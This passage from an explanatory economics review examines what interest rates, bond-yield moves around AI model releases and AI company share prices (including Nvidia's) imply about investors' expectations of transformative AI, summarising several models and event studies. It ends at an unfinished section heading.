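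A second objection is that a bet on higher rates could tie up money for years and pay off only when money no longer matters. Chow and colleagues reply that this would happen only if transformative AI arrived very suddenly and investors saw no sign of it beforehand. If it arrived more gradually, prices would have time to adjust, and a fund of inflation-protected bonds with an average life of about 20 years would lose roughly 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points.

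They also point out that someone who expects transformative AI can benefit from low rates even if bond prices never move. A philanthropist who expects it by 2035, for example, could borrow now and spend the money on AI safety research. Ordinary people can stop saving, but no bank will lend them several times their income on the grounds that they expect to be rich in ten years. If only people without much wealth to lend or borrow against held this belief, it would therefore have little effect on rates.

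### What money will buy

The formula assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they become richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". An economy can grow by making more of the same goods or by inventing new ones, and new goods give people new reasons to want money. A tenth television adds little, but if AI invented a treatment that added 20 healthy years, a rich person might want an extra dollar in 2050 more than one today, and would save for it.

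New goods lower *γ* in the formula. To keep the real rate at 3% while the economy grows by 30% a year, they would have to reduce *γ* from 1 to about 0.07, removing more than 90% of growth's usual effect on the rate. History suggests a smaller reduction. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argued that new goods have slowed the decline in the value of extra consumption but not reversed it, and that most investors who expected AI to make them rich would probably still expect each extra dollar to matter less. Chow and colleagues now acknowledge the objection in their paper. On this view, low rates are still evidence against widespread expectations of transformative AI, but weaker evidence than the simple formula implies.

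Fear of becoming poorer is harder to answer. People who worry about hard times save more, which economists call precautionary saving, and the extra savings lower interest rates. Suppose investors give explosive growth a 10% chance, as before, but also see a 10% chance that AI will leave them with half the consumption they would otherwise have in 30 years. A promise of $100 is worth twice as much to them in that case, or $81.31, and the price becomes:

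0.8 × $40.66 + 0.1 × $0.61 + 0.1 × $81.31 = $40.72

That is a yield of 3.0%, the same as with no transformative AI. The two effects on the price almost exactly cancel, so an investor could give AI a 20% chance of changing life enormously without any sign in the yield.

Chow and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. When they added a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053, Cotra's timeline still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points, instead of about three. Their version is milder because people keep what they have in a stagnant economy, while someone who loses a career to AI may end up poorer.

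### Other reasons for high rates

Real rates could also rise for reasons unrelated to a belief in transformative AI. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in the ordinary 10-year US yield between late February and September 2026 came from the real yield. Expected inflation therefore explains little of the increase, but several other explanations remain.

Government debt can also raise rates, because a government that borrows more has to offer higher rates to find enough lenders. For decades, stronger forces pushed rates down. Silicon Continent's *r without g* cites an estimate that aging, inequality and slower growth increased Americans' desire to hold assets by 415% of yearly output between 1950 and 2024, while the supply of assets rose by only 31%. If that balance is now reversing, rates could keep rising even if AI disappoints.

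Borrowing for data centers also pushes interest rates up. Halperin gave the example of a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever by a company with a strong credit rating. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the capital spending of the largest US technology companies implies high expected economic growth, though with great uncertainty. But the borrowing raises rates today whether or not that growth comes, so a high rate could reflect the construction boom alone.

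Christensen and Rudebusch tried to separate some of these causes. They studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. By many estimates, it has risen about one percentage point in the US since 2020. Using four models of bond prices, they added up the changes in the estimated rate during three-day windows around important news. News about government finances accounted for about 20% of the rise, which is probably an overestimate because they counted so many events. The estimated rate fell around AI model releases, and news from Federal Reserve meetings didn't explain the rise either.

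Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle, and caution that their sample is short and that they may have chosen the wrong events. Because their method covers only particular days, it could also miss a gradual change in investors' views about AI or government debt. Haver Analytics reports that the average natural rate in 11 advanced economies has recovered from about −0.3% after the financial crisis to roughly 1.2%. So the cause probably isn't confined to the United States, but worldwide belief in AI-driven growth and rising public debt would fit that pattern equally well.

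These other causes do little to support the idea that investors expect transformative AI even though interest rates don't show it. If government debt explains one percentage point of today's 3% yield, less of the yield is left for AI to explain. Something would have to be pulling rates down to hide a strong belief in explosive growth.

### Maresca's two models

The economist Caleb Maresca of New York University has built one model in which expectations of transformative AI raise interest rates sharply and another in which they lower them. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI replaces all human labor on the day it arrives. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it. Each household's share depends on

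(its capital / the average household's capital)<sup>*λ*</sup>,

where *λ* measures how much wealth matters. If *λ* is 0, every household gets the same share. If it is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor.

A household that expects this has a new reason to buy capital, since each dollar of it also gives the owner a claim on AI's future wages. Suppose there is a 4% chance that transformative AI will arrive next year, and that each dollar of capital would then bring AI labor worth $2. The claim is worth about 8 cents. Someone who lends the dollar instead gives up the claim, so they will ask for about eight percentage points more interest than the capital itself earns.

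With *λ* at 1 and forecasts based on Cotra or Metaculus, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% when *λ* is 0. Households also consume less and save more, which lowers the ordinary return on capital. Because they are all competing for a fixed amount of AI labor, the extra saving doesn't put any household ahead of the others.

Maresca's 2026 paper finds the opposite. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as economic growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when companies adopt AI very quickly.

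In this model, some households live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets such as shares. They fear that AI will take their income, and they can't buy a claim on what AI earns. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, they respond by saving as much as they can in safe assets, which drives the safe rate down. This happens even though the economy is growing quickly, because the safe rate is set by the demand of these savers, who expect to be poorer.

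Access to risky assets is therefore what reverses the result:

| | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can buy AI-related capital | Every household | Only some households |
| How workers prepare for AI | They compete to own capital | They save in safe assets |
| Effect on interest rates | One-year rates rise to 10–16% | The safe rate falls to near zero |

In 2023, Chow and colleagues thought inequality would only dampen the effect. They argued that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, so their desire to spend early would dominate, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone. In Maresca's 2026 model, wealthy people's optimism about AI need not raise the safe rate, because workers are so eager to lend. But if the safe rate is near zero and shares return more than 20%, shareholders have a strong incentive to borrow from workers and invest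 the money, which would push the safe rate back up. The model's result depends on how far risk or limits on borrowing hold shareholders back.

Andrews and Farboodi summarize further ways that other economists think AI could lower rates. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, adding to the supply of savings. Faster growth might also improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, so that investors accept a lower yield.

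Maresca regards the two papers as opposite ends of the range of theoretical possibilities. Many American workers own some shares through retirement accounts, but few own enough to replace their wages, so the truth is probably somewhere in between. Short-term rates don't fit the 2025 model, since two-year US government bonds yielded only 4.86% in early December 2026, before subtracting inflation. This could mean the model is wrong, or that most households don't expect transformative AI as soon as Cotra and Metaculus do. The 2026 model is harder to test with bonds because it predicts little change in their yields. It predicts the largest effect on the equity premium, which nobody can observe directly because it depends on the returns shareholders expect.

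## How government bond yields moved when AI models were released

It is easier to infer what investors think of AI from how yields change around AI news than from the level of a yield alone, such as 3%. Most other influences on yields change little in a few weeks, and the effects of those that do should roughly cancel out over many pieces of news. This method, called an event study, compares price changes around chosen dates with price changes at other times.

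*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined how government bond yields moved when new AI models were released, and found that they fell. In theory, yields should have risen if investors expected better AI to speed up economic growth. An early version of the study covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version, retitled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30.

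### Thirty release dates

The release dates run from ChatGPT's on November 30, 2022, to GPT-5.2's on December 11, 2025. Andrews and Farboodi counted major new models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies' models ranked near the top most often on Arena, a site where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 after it. They repeated the analysis with 15 days on either side.

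On average, yields on US government bonds fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after a model's release. A ten-basis-point fall adds about 3% to today's price of a payment due in 30 years. Yields on inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop.

Yields began to fall about 10 to 15 trading days before the release. News may have leaked, since labs show some models to outsiders early. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But the early fall may also mean that something other than the release was moving yields.

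### Separating the overlapping windows

Many trading days belong to several windows, because thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, more than twice as many as the whole period contains. For example, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on January 30, 2025, and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day, so a change in yields on January 31 could be a response to either.

Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression that estimates a separate effect on yields for each day in the window, with one number for the day of a release, another for the day after, and so on. January 31 was both o3-mini's release day and the day after Gemini's, so the regression adds those two numbers, along with the numbers for any other releases nearby, to predict that day's change in yields. It finds the numbers that best fit the daily changes over the whole period. Adding them up across the window gives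 the total effect of a typical release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect, which is surely false, but it avoids counting the same change in yields several times when windows overlap.

### Testing for luck

Thirty release dates might happen to fall in weeks when yields were dropping anyway. Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to check how easily that could happen. They picked random trading days, with as many in each calendar year as there were real releases, and ran the same regression on them. They repeated this 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that produced a result at least as extreme as the real one, so a low p-value means that luck is an unlikely explanation.

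Random dates may not be spaced like real release dates, because labs sometimes hurry to release a model after a rival does. A time-shift test avoids this problem by keeping the real release dates and sliding the record of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. The releases keep their spacing but no longer line up with the yields from their actual dates. The test needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it leaves out models released after July 7, 2025.

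Andrews and Farboodi tested a dozen yields, and one of them could look unusual by chance, so they also corrected the p-values for the number of tests. With 15 days on either side of a release, the corrected p-value was 0.039 in the permutation test and 0.080 in the time-shift test. With 30 days, the p-values were 0.132 and 0.150. Only 0.039 is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Using two windows also raises the chance that a result looks significant by luck. Doubling each test's smaller p-value corrects for this and gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence that yields fall around model releases in general is therefore only suggestive.

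### Good news and bad news about AI progress

The evidence is stronger for releases that were good news about AI progress. To identify them, Andrews and Farboodi looked at when Metaculus users expected the first general AI system. The median date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The falls in yields were concentrated in the first group, as the corrected p-values show:

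| Test | Days on either side | Forecast moved earlier (17 dates) | Forecast moved later (13 dates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 15 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation | 30 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time-shift | 15 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time-shift | 30 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the rankings, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ. Releases that brought the forecast forward the most tended to come with the largest falls in yields. The correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, and the corrected p-value for all the yields together was 0.003. But over the longer window, the relationship was weak and could easily have been luck (p = 0.441).

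Yields didn't rise after bad news about AI, as they presumably should if good news lowers them. The "bad" releases may not have been very bad. The average forecast on a separate Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the 13 others. Most of these changes came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was already above 95% by the fall of 2023.

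Removing any single release date changed the result little, even the date of GPT-4's release, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Removing some combinations of two or three dates made the result statistically insignificant but didn't reverse its direction. Yields also fell around good-news releases in each of the three periods that Andrews and Farboodi examined separately: up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

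### Growth, extinction and abundance

Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the size of the fall using a model much like the Ramsey rule for real interest rates. They estimated that the real rate for loans starting ten years in the future fell by 0.098 percentage points around the average release. They assumed that an extra percentage point of growth adds two points to the rate, so if growth expectations explain the whole fall, investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points. If growth expectations didn't change, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome must have fallen by the full 0.098 points.

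An extreme outcome in this model is either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money. A promise of $100 would be worthless in both cases, so both possibilities lower a bond's price in the same way, and we can't tell from the price which one investors have in mind.

Changes in the perceived chance of extreme outcomes can't fully explain how bond prices moved. If the chance that money becomes worthless fell from 10% to 9%, an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one due on the same date should both rise in price by 1.1%, because both would be worthless if money were. But long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors also lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

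Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower yields, because people save more as a precaution. In the model, this effect would be stronger for longer-term bonds, but Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern.

The effects look small for one release but very large for 30 combined. If they all lasted, forecasts of yearly growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, for example from 2% to about 0.5%. A fall in the chance of extinction or abundance is no easier to believe as an explanation. The yearly chance would have had to fall by 2.93 points, so it must have started at 2.93% or higher, which implies at least a 59% chance of one of these outcomes within 30 years. By the Ramsey rule, that chance alone should have put real yields above 2.9% at the end of 2022, but the 30-year real yield was 1.6%.

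### Closed and open models

The economist Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, had noticed the same problem in the first version of the study. The estimated effects for 2023 and 2024 added up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points in long-term yields, which averaged only about 4.25%. Nearly all the models in that version were closed, so people could use them only through the developer. It left out most open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, modify and run.

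Björkegren studied 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, 24 of them closed and 23 open-weight. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, yields fell around closed models and rose around open ones:

| Releases | 30-year Treasury yield | 30-year TIPS yield |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Fell 13–18 basis points | Fell 7–10 basis points |
| Open-weight models | Rose 11–15 basis points | Rose 7–9 basis points |
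| Difference | 27–30 basis points | 15–18 basis points |

When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the effect was close to zero, which largely removes the puzzle of the 1.5 points. The difference between the two groups is more certain than either effect alone. In some tests, the rise around open models in particular was hard to distinguish from yields' ordinary upward trend.

It is unclear why a model's license should matter. Open and closed models use much the same technology, so news that AI is improving should move yields in the same direction whether it comes from an open or a closed model. Björkegren found no consistent difference between strong and weak models, or between Chinese open models and others, so the split doesn't seem to arise because open models tend to be less capable or because many come from China. One possible reason is that open models let more companies build their own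 AI systems. Those companies would need to borrow, which would push rates up.

Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. This seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, but different samples may explain the disagreement. If good news from closed models lowers yields and good news from open models raises them, the effects would cancel out in a sample like Björkegren's, where half the models are open. Björkegren's estimates weakly suggest this pattern but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which both publish open-weight models, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the evidence was weaker. The Metaculus result may not hold at all, but if it does, it probably holds mainly for closed models.

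### Why better AI might lower yields

**Lower expected growth.** *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, October 2025) leaned toward the model's own interpretation. They wrote that falling yields suggest "investors are revising expectations downward" (quoted from the copy published by Addis Fortune), and called this a puzzle given the high share prices of technology companies. The puzzle is greater now that they have found that the falls were concentrated around good news. Investors would have to expect less growth, or less chance of an extreme outcome, each time AI progressed faster than forecasters had expected.

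By July 2026 they had become more cautious. They now conclude that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show whether growth expectations rose or fell.

If AI shifts wealth away from workers, good news about AI could lead people who live on their wages to buy more government bonds, as in Maresca's 2026 model. PIMCO makes a similar argument, comparing AI to a risk shock for households.

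This could help explain why closed and open models have different effects, since more of the gains from closed models go to a few companies. If so, the owners of those companies should get richer on good AI news. But Andrews and Farboodi found that for most of the window, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares did much better or worse than usual around good-news releases. Share prices are so volatile that a modest gain could have gone unnoticed, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had no listed shares at the time.

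**A savings glut.** Caballero (2025), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, describes an economy in which AI takes over workers' tasks and the income goes to the owners of capital. The richer these owners become, the larger the share of their income they save, and all that saving lowers interest rates. Once the economy has settled down, the real interest rate in the model is

*ρ* / (1 + *θW*),

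where *ρ* is impatience, *W* is the owners' wealth and *θ* measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If *ρ* is 4% and *θW* is one-third, the rate is 3%. If the owners' wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 2.4%.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. In Caballero's January 2026 draft, the return that investors require falls slowly at first, then faster as AI spreads. In the July 2026 version, companies' demand for investment raises interest rates during the boom, and rates fall only after companies have built enough AI capital. A 30-year yield could still fall at once, because it depends on rates over the whole 30 years, but short-term yields should rise. Short-term yields also fell around good-news releases, and among inflation-protected bonds, yields fell most on the shortest.

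Lustig, Kung and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that tax revenue depends heavily on growth, while government spending mostly doesn't. When slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, spending falls by only about eight cents. Faster growth therefore makes government debt safer, because it leaves more money to repay bondholders.

They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or 4.2%, to the market value of US government debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points (abstract of their working paper, in Lewis (2026), *Money Supplies*). The calculation already allows for a rise in real interest rates from faster growth.

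In their own count of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over 15 days. At the same rate, each release would have had to raise expected growth by only about 0.013 points a year, or 0.22 points for all 17. That is much easier to believe than a fall of 1.47 points. It also weakens the claim that investors take transformative AI seriously, because an extra 0.22 points of growth is far from transformative.

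The explanation works only if investors already worry about the government's finances. Lustig (2026) provides some evidence that they do, finding that the extra price investors pay for the safety of US bonds has shrunk in recent years. But Congress could give the extra revenue away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. Spending might also rise if AI puts people out of work. Fortune (2026) reports a Yale Budget Lab finding that AI could completely reverse the rise in US debt only if the government didn't support the workers displaced by AI.

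Andrews and Farboodi also found little sign of this effect in other prices. If US debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price showed no clear pattern around the releases. Less worry that the government would let inflation erode its debts could explain the larger gains on ordinary bonds, but not why yields also fell on inflation-protected bonds, whose holders are already protected against inflation.

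**Coincidence** is still a serious possibility with so few dates, especially since the result changes so much with the choice of models and window. PIMCO's data are evidence against it. The five-year real interest rate that investors expect five years from now has risen by roughly 100 basis points since January 2023. On 43 days when labs released important models, it fell by a total of roughly 100 basis points, so it rose by about 200 on all other days combined.

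If that rate typically moves by 6 basis points a day, the total for 43 random days would usually be within about 40 points of zero, so a fall of 100 would be quite unlikely by chance. But Andrews and Farboodi studied many of the same releases, so PIMCO's result does not independently confirm theirs. PIMCO also sells bond funds, which gives it a reason to favor the idea that AI is good for bonds.

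### What further releases could show

Labs have released many more models since December 2025, so researchers can test the result on dates outside the original sample. They should choose the labs, the window and the rule for identifying good news before looking at the yields. Doubling the number of dates to 60 would reduce the margin of error by about 30% if the releases were independent. The reduction would be smaller if more frequent releases made the windows overlap even more than in 2025, which had 16 of the original 30 dates.

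Borrowing for data centers may make the 2026 data harder to interpret. Investors quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) think new bonds from AI companies are competing with long-dated government bonds and pushing up yields. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), however, points out that many of these companies now pay interest rates closer to ordinary corporate rates, so their bonds are becoming less of a substitute for government debt. If an impressive model leads companies to borrow more, yields might rise around its release even though the forces that lowered them before still apply.

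Researchers could also look beyond US yields, because the explanations make different predictions about what else should happen after good news about AI:

| Explanation | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Lower expected growth | Economists and investors lower their growth forecasts |
| Wealth shifting away from workers | Households that depend on wages save more |
| A savings glut | Short-term yields rise while long-term yields fall |
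| Safer public debt | US yields fall more than those of countries with little debt |
| Coincidence | The effect shrinks toward zero as releases accumulate |

Open-weight models have usually been behind the best closed models, so it is hard to tell whether investors respond to the license or to something else about the strongest models. If yields rose when an open model clearly beat every closed one, the license would be the more likely cause. A single release would not be enough to confirm this, because yields often move by ten basis points in a month for reasons unrelated to AI.

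## What the share prices of AI companies imply

A government bond pays the same amount whether or not AI makes companies rich, so its yield is only indirect evidence of what investors expect from AI. Share prices of AI companies are tied more directly to AI sales, but they also depend on how long profits last, who receives them and how heavily investors discount them. AI could become far more capable without improving any of these for shareholders.

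### Nvidia's price worked backwards

Starting from Nvidia's share price, instead of from a forecast of its profits, and solving for growth shows what a buyer has to believe.

Nvidia's shares traded at $139.58 around noon on December 4, 2026, down 7.3% on the day (Faisal, *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%*, 2026). They closed down 7.81% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026), which implies a closing price of about $139. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in its latest quarter. At that pace it would earn $10.80 a share in a year on revenue of $463 billion, a net profit margin of 56%. The closing price is about 13 times that yearly profit.

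The ten-year US government bond yielded 5.02% that day. Adding five percentage points for the risk of owning shares gives a discount rate of about 10%. Suppose that the margin stays at 56%, that shareholders benefit from all of the profit, and that revenue grows at a rate *g* for five years and at 4% a year after that. The price should then be

*P* = *E* × [*x* + *x*<sup>2</sup> + *x*<sup>3</sup> + *x*<sup>4</sup> + *x*<sup>5</sup> + *x*<sup>5</sup> × 1.04/(*r* − 0.04)],

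where *E* is the $10.80, *r* is the discount rate and *x* is (1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*). At a price of $139, *g* is about −3%. A buyer could earn 10% a year even if Nvidia's revenue shrank by 3% a year until late 2031 before returning to ordinary growth.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| What changes | Yearly revenue growth required for five years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −3% |
| Discount rate of 12% | 4% |
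| Discount rate of 15% | 12% |
| No growth after the fifth year | 6% |
| Profit margin halves to 28% | 13% |
| Shareholders benefit from only 43% of profit | 17% |
| Profit margin of 28% and discount rate of 15% | 31% |
| Share price of $157 | 0% |
| Share price of $248 | 11% |

The 43% is the share of profit that Nvidia returned to shareholders last quarter through dividends and share buybacks. That row is too harsh, because the company still owns the money it kept. The $157 row uses the share price implied by Faisal's report that an 8% fall wiped out roughly $330 billion, which is higher than the quoted price. The $248 row uses the price in early October, when the company was worth almost $6 trillion.

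Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) describes even that record price as near a multi-year low relative to profits. If Nvidia's profits stayed at their current level forever, the shares would be worth $108, more than three-quarters of the December price. Buyers therefore need to believe that companies will keep buying AI chips, but not that AI will transform the economy.

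In August Nvidia forecast revenue growth of 70% for its next financial year, to about $720 billion, and it has since raised the growth forecast to 75%. If revenue grows by 70% and the margin holds, shares bought at $139 would return 10% a year even if profits then shrank by about 2% a year forever. The price alone can't show whether investors expect the boom to end, expect competition to cut the margin, or think 10% is too small a return for the risk.

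Some of the discount is unrelated to AI. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) reports that Nvidia missed the deadline for its quarterly report and cited "material weaknesses" following events involving Jensen Huang. Investors who don't fully trust the $10.80 figure will pay less for the shares.

Only the row with growth of 31% a year would require an extraordinary boom. In that row, Nvidia's revenue would have to reach about $1.8 trillion, well above the $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion that analysts expect the largest data-center companies to spend in total in 2030. An analyst can make the same $139 share price look cheap or absurdly high by assuming a different margin and discount rate.

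### How better AI could lower share prices

Competition could hold down the profits of AI companies even if AI changed the world. Some of Nvidia's biggest customers now make their own chips. Wachter and Wachter note that Anthropic has committed to using five gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and OpenAI two gigawatts, starting in 2027, and that Alphabet has contracts to supply its own chips to others. If these chips were good enough to halve Nvidia's margin and its sales stayed the same, its shares would lose about half their value, while AI developers would get cheaper computing power.

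A government could have the same effect by taxing away half the profits. Profits could also go to companies whose shares the public can't buy, such as OpenAI, or to workers and customers through higher pay and lower prices.

Higher interest rates could reduce share prices more than any of these. Suppose a company's profits grow as fast as the economy, and investors discount them at the real rate given by the Ramsey rule, with impatience of 1%, plus five percentage points for risk. The table shows its share price as a multiple of this year's profit. As before, *γ* measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

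| | Growth of 2% a year | Growth of 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1 | 17 | 22 |
| *γ* = 2 | 13 | 4 |

If *γ* is 1, multiplying the growth rate by fifteen raises the shares' value by only about a quarter, because the discount rate rises almost as much as the growth rate. If *γ* is 2, as Andrews and Farboodi assumed when they interpreted bond yields, the same change cuts the shares' value by more than 70%.

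Wachter and Wachter find the first pattern in a more detailed model. In their model, a claim on everything people will ever consume costs 49.5 times this year's consumption whether or not AI booms are possible, because higher growth raises the price exactly as much as higher discount rates lower it. This result depends on their assumption about how willing people are to shift spending between years.

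These calculations apply to companies that grow with the economy. Shares in a company that captured a growing part of world output could still rise sharply. But even an investor who is sure that transformative AI is coming has to work out which company that will be.

### Buying shares as insurance

People might also pay a high price for AI shares because they are afraid of AI. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models this in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). Chen's "singularity" is a sudden leap in AI productivity that takes income away from typical investors.

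In the main example, the leap raises the economy's total consumption by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. Most of the gains go to people who own AI companies privately, through founders' stakes and other shares that the household can't buy. The household can buy listed AI shares, whose dividends more than triple because AI companies now account for a bigger part of a bigger economy. Dividends from other companies rise by only 20%.

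The household values those AI dividends highly because they arrive when it is poor. Chen sets *γ* at 4, so when consumption falls to 0.75 of its old level, an extra dollar is worth 0.75<sup>−4</sup>, or about 3.2, times as much. AI shares also pay 3.2 times the dividends at that point. Someone who fears losing their job to AI therefore has a reason to own Nvidia shares as insurance.

A small chance of the leap is enough to affect prices:

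| Yearly chance of the leap | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

Solving the same equations for a leap that leaves the household better off shows how much of this comes from fear. The chance of the leap is still 1% a year, and AI dividends still more than triple.

| Effect of the leap on the household's consumption | AI shares | Other shares |
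|---|---|---|
| Falls by 25% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| Doesn't change | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Rises by 50% | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| There is no chance of a leap | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Most of the high price therefore comes from fear. If the household shared fully in the gains, AI shares would be worth slightly less than if the leap were impossible, because the extra dividends would arrive when the household was already rich. In this model, AI share prices could rise because investors have become more afraid of AI, even if they don't expect the leap any sooner.

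A risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares, since insurance is useless if nobody is alive to collect it. If one leap in five killed everyone, the price in the 1% case would fall from 26.5 to 20.5 years of dividends. Taxing AI owners and giving the money to households would also lower the price, because households would need less insurance.

Most of the premium would also disappear if households could buy the privately held shares. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let households buy some of these shares, so the model predicts that it made other AI shares slightly less valuable as insurance. A change that small would be hard to detect among that month's swings in share prices.

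The evidence for the model is thin. Chen points out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster growth in technology companies' profits could explain the gap even if investors don't fear AI. Nvidia, the most famous AI stock, currently costs 13 times yearly profit, and it would probably cost more if households were paying heavily for insurance against AI.

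AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline. In a preface written without them, Chen admits that one proposition, about why households might want to block AI development, is wrong as stated. The mistake doesn't affect the prices above.

### What the spending implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to be to justify what the largest technology companies are spending on it. They assume that these companies expect to at least break even on that spending.

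Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and that spending was exactly enough to replace what wore out, they owned about $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend an estimated $2,452 billion.

In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor *m*, the companies have to expand their equipment from $620 billion to *m* times that amount, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. The spending matches the total when

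*m* = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7.

When *m* is 2.7, the companies in the model own about $1.67 trillion of equipment. They spend roughly $1.2 trillion in the first year to reach that level and $1.25 trillion on replacements over the next three years. Actual spending has risen gradually, so the model matches total spending but not its timing. The 2027 figure of $1.09 trillion is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, because none of the companies has given formal guidance for that year.

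A factor of 2.7 in one small industry adds only about 5% to US output by 2030. The larger forecasts come from the possibility of further leaps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030:

| Scenario | Probability | Added to output by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (no further leap) | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative (one) | 50% | 20% | 19% |
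| Singularity (two) | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a leap happens. They did not derive the probabilities from spending data. The spending supports the 5%, and the rest of the table shows what would follow if executives' more ambitious hopes had a 50% chance of coming true.

Even the "singularity" adds only about 8 percentage points a year to growth, far below the 30% a year that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish require for transformative AI. It also falls short of what some AI executives predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion together, and calculate that reaching this output would take about three more leaps.

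For the years after 2030, they use stock prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06%. They add a 5% risk premium to a 30-year real bond yield of 2.7% to get a real discount rate of roughly 8%. Dividends then have to grow by about 7% a year after inflation, forever, according to the formula analysts use for steady growth. In the model, that growth requires a 4% chance of another leap each year.

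The 7% figure is probably too high, because it leaves out the money that companies spend buying back their own shares. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders last quarter, but only about $6 billion of that came from its dividend of 25 cents a share. If the companies in the index returned another 1.5% of their value each year through buybacks, the required growth in total payments would fall to about 5.5%. A risk premium of 3% instead of 5% would lower it by another two percentage points. The resulting growth rate would still be fast by historical standards, but much less remarkable than 7%.

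The estimate of 2.7 could also be wrong. Executives may be too optimistic, or each company may be spending as if it will win a market that only one or two can win. To test the second possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The productivity gain needed to justify the spending ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle therefore depends most on AI succeeding, and by December 4 its shares had fallen to their lowest level in more than three years.

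Overinvestment might not be wasted. Caballero argues that overpriced AI shares can pay for enough AI equipment to leave the economy permanently richer, even after the shares fall. High prices would then help cause some of the growth they seem to imply.

### How shares reacted to ChatGPT and DeepSeek
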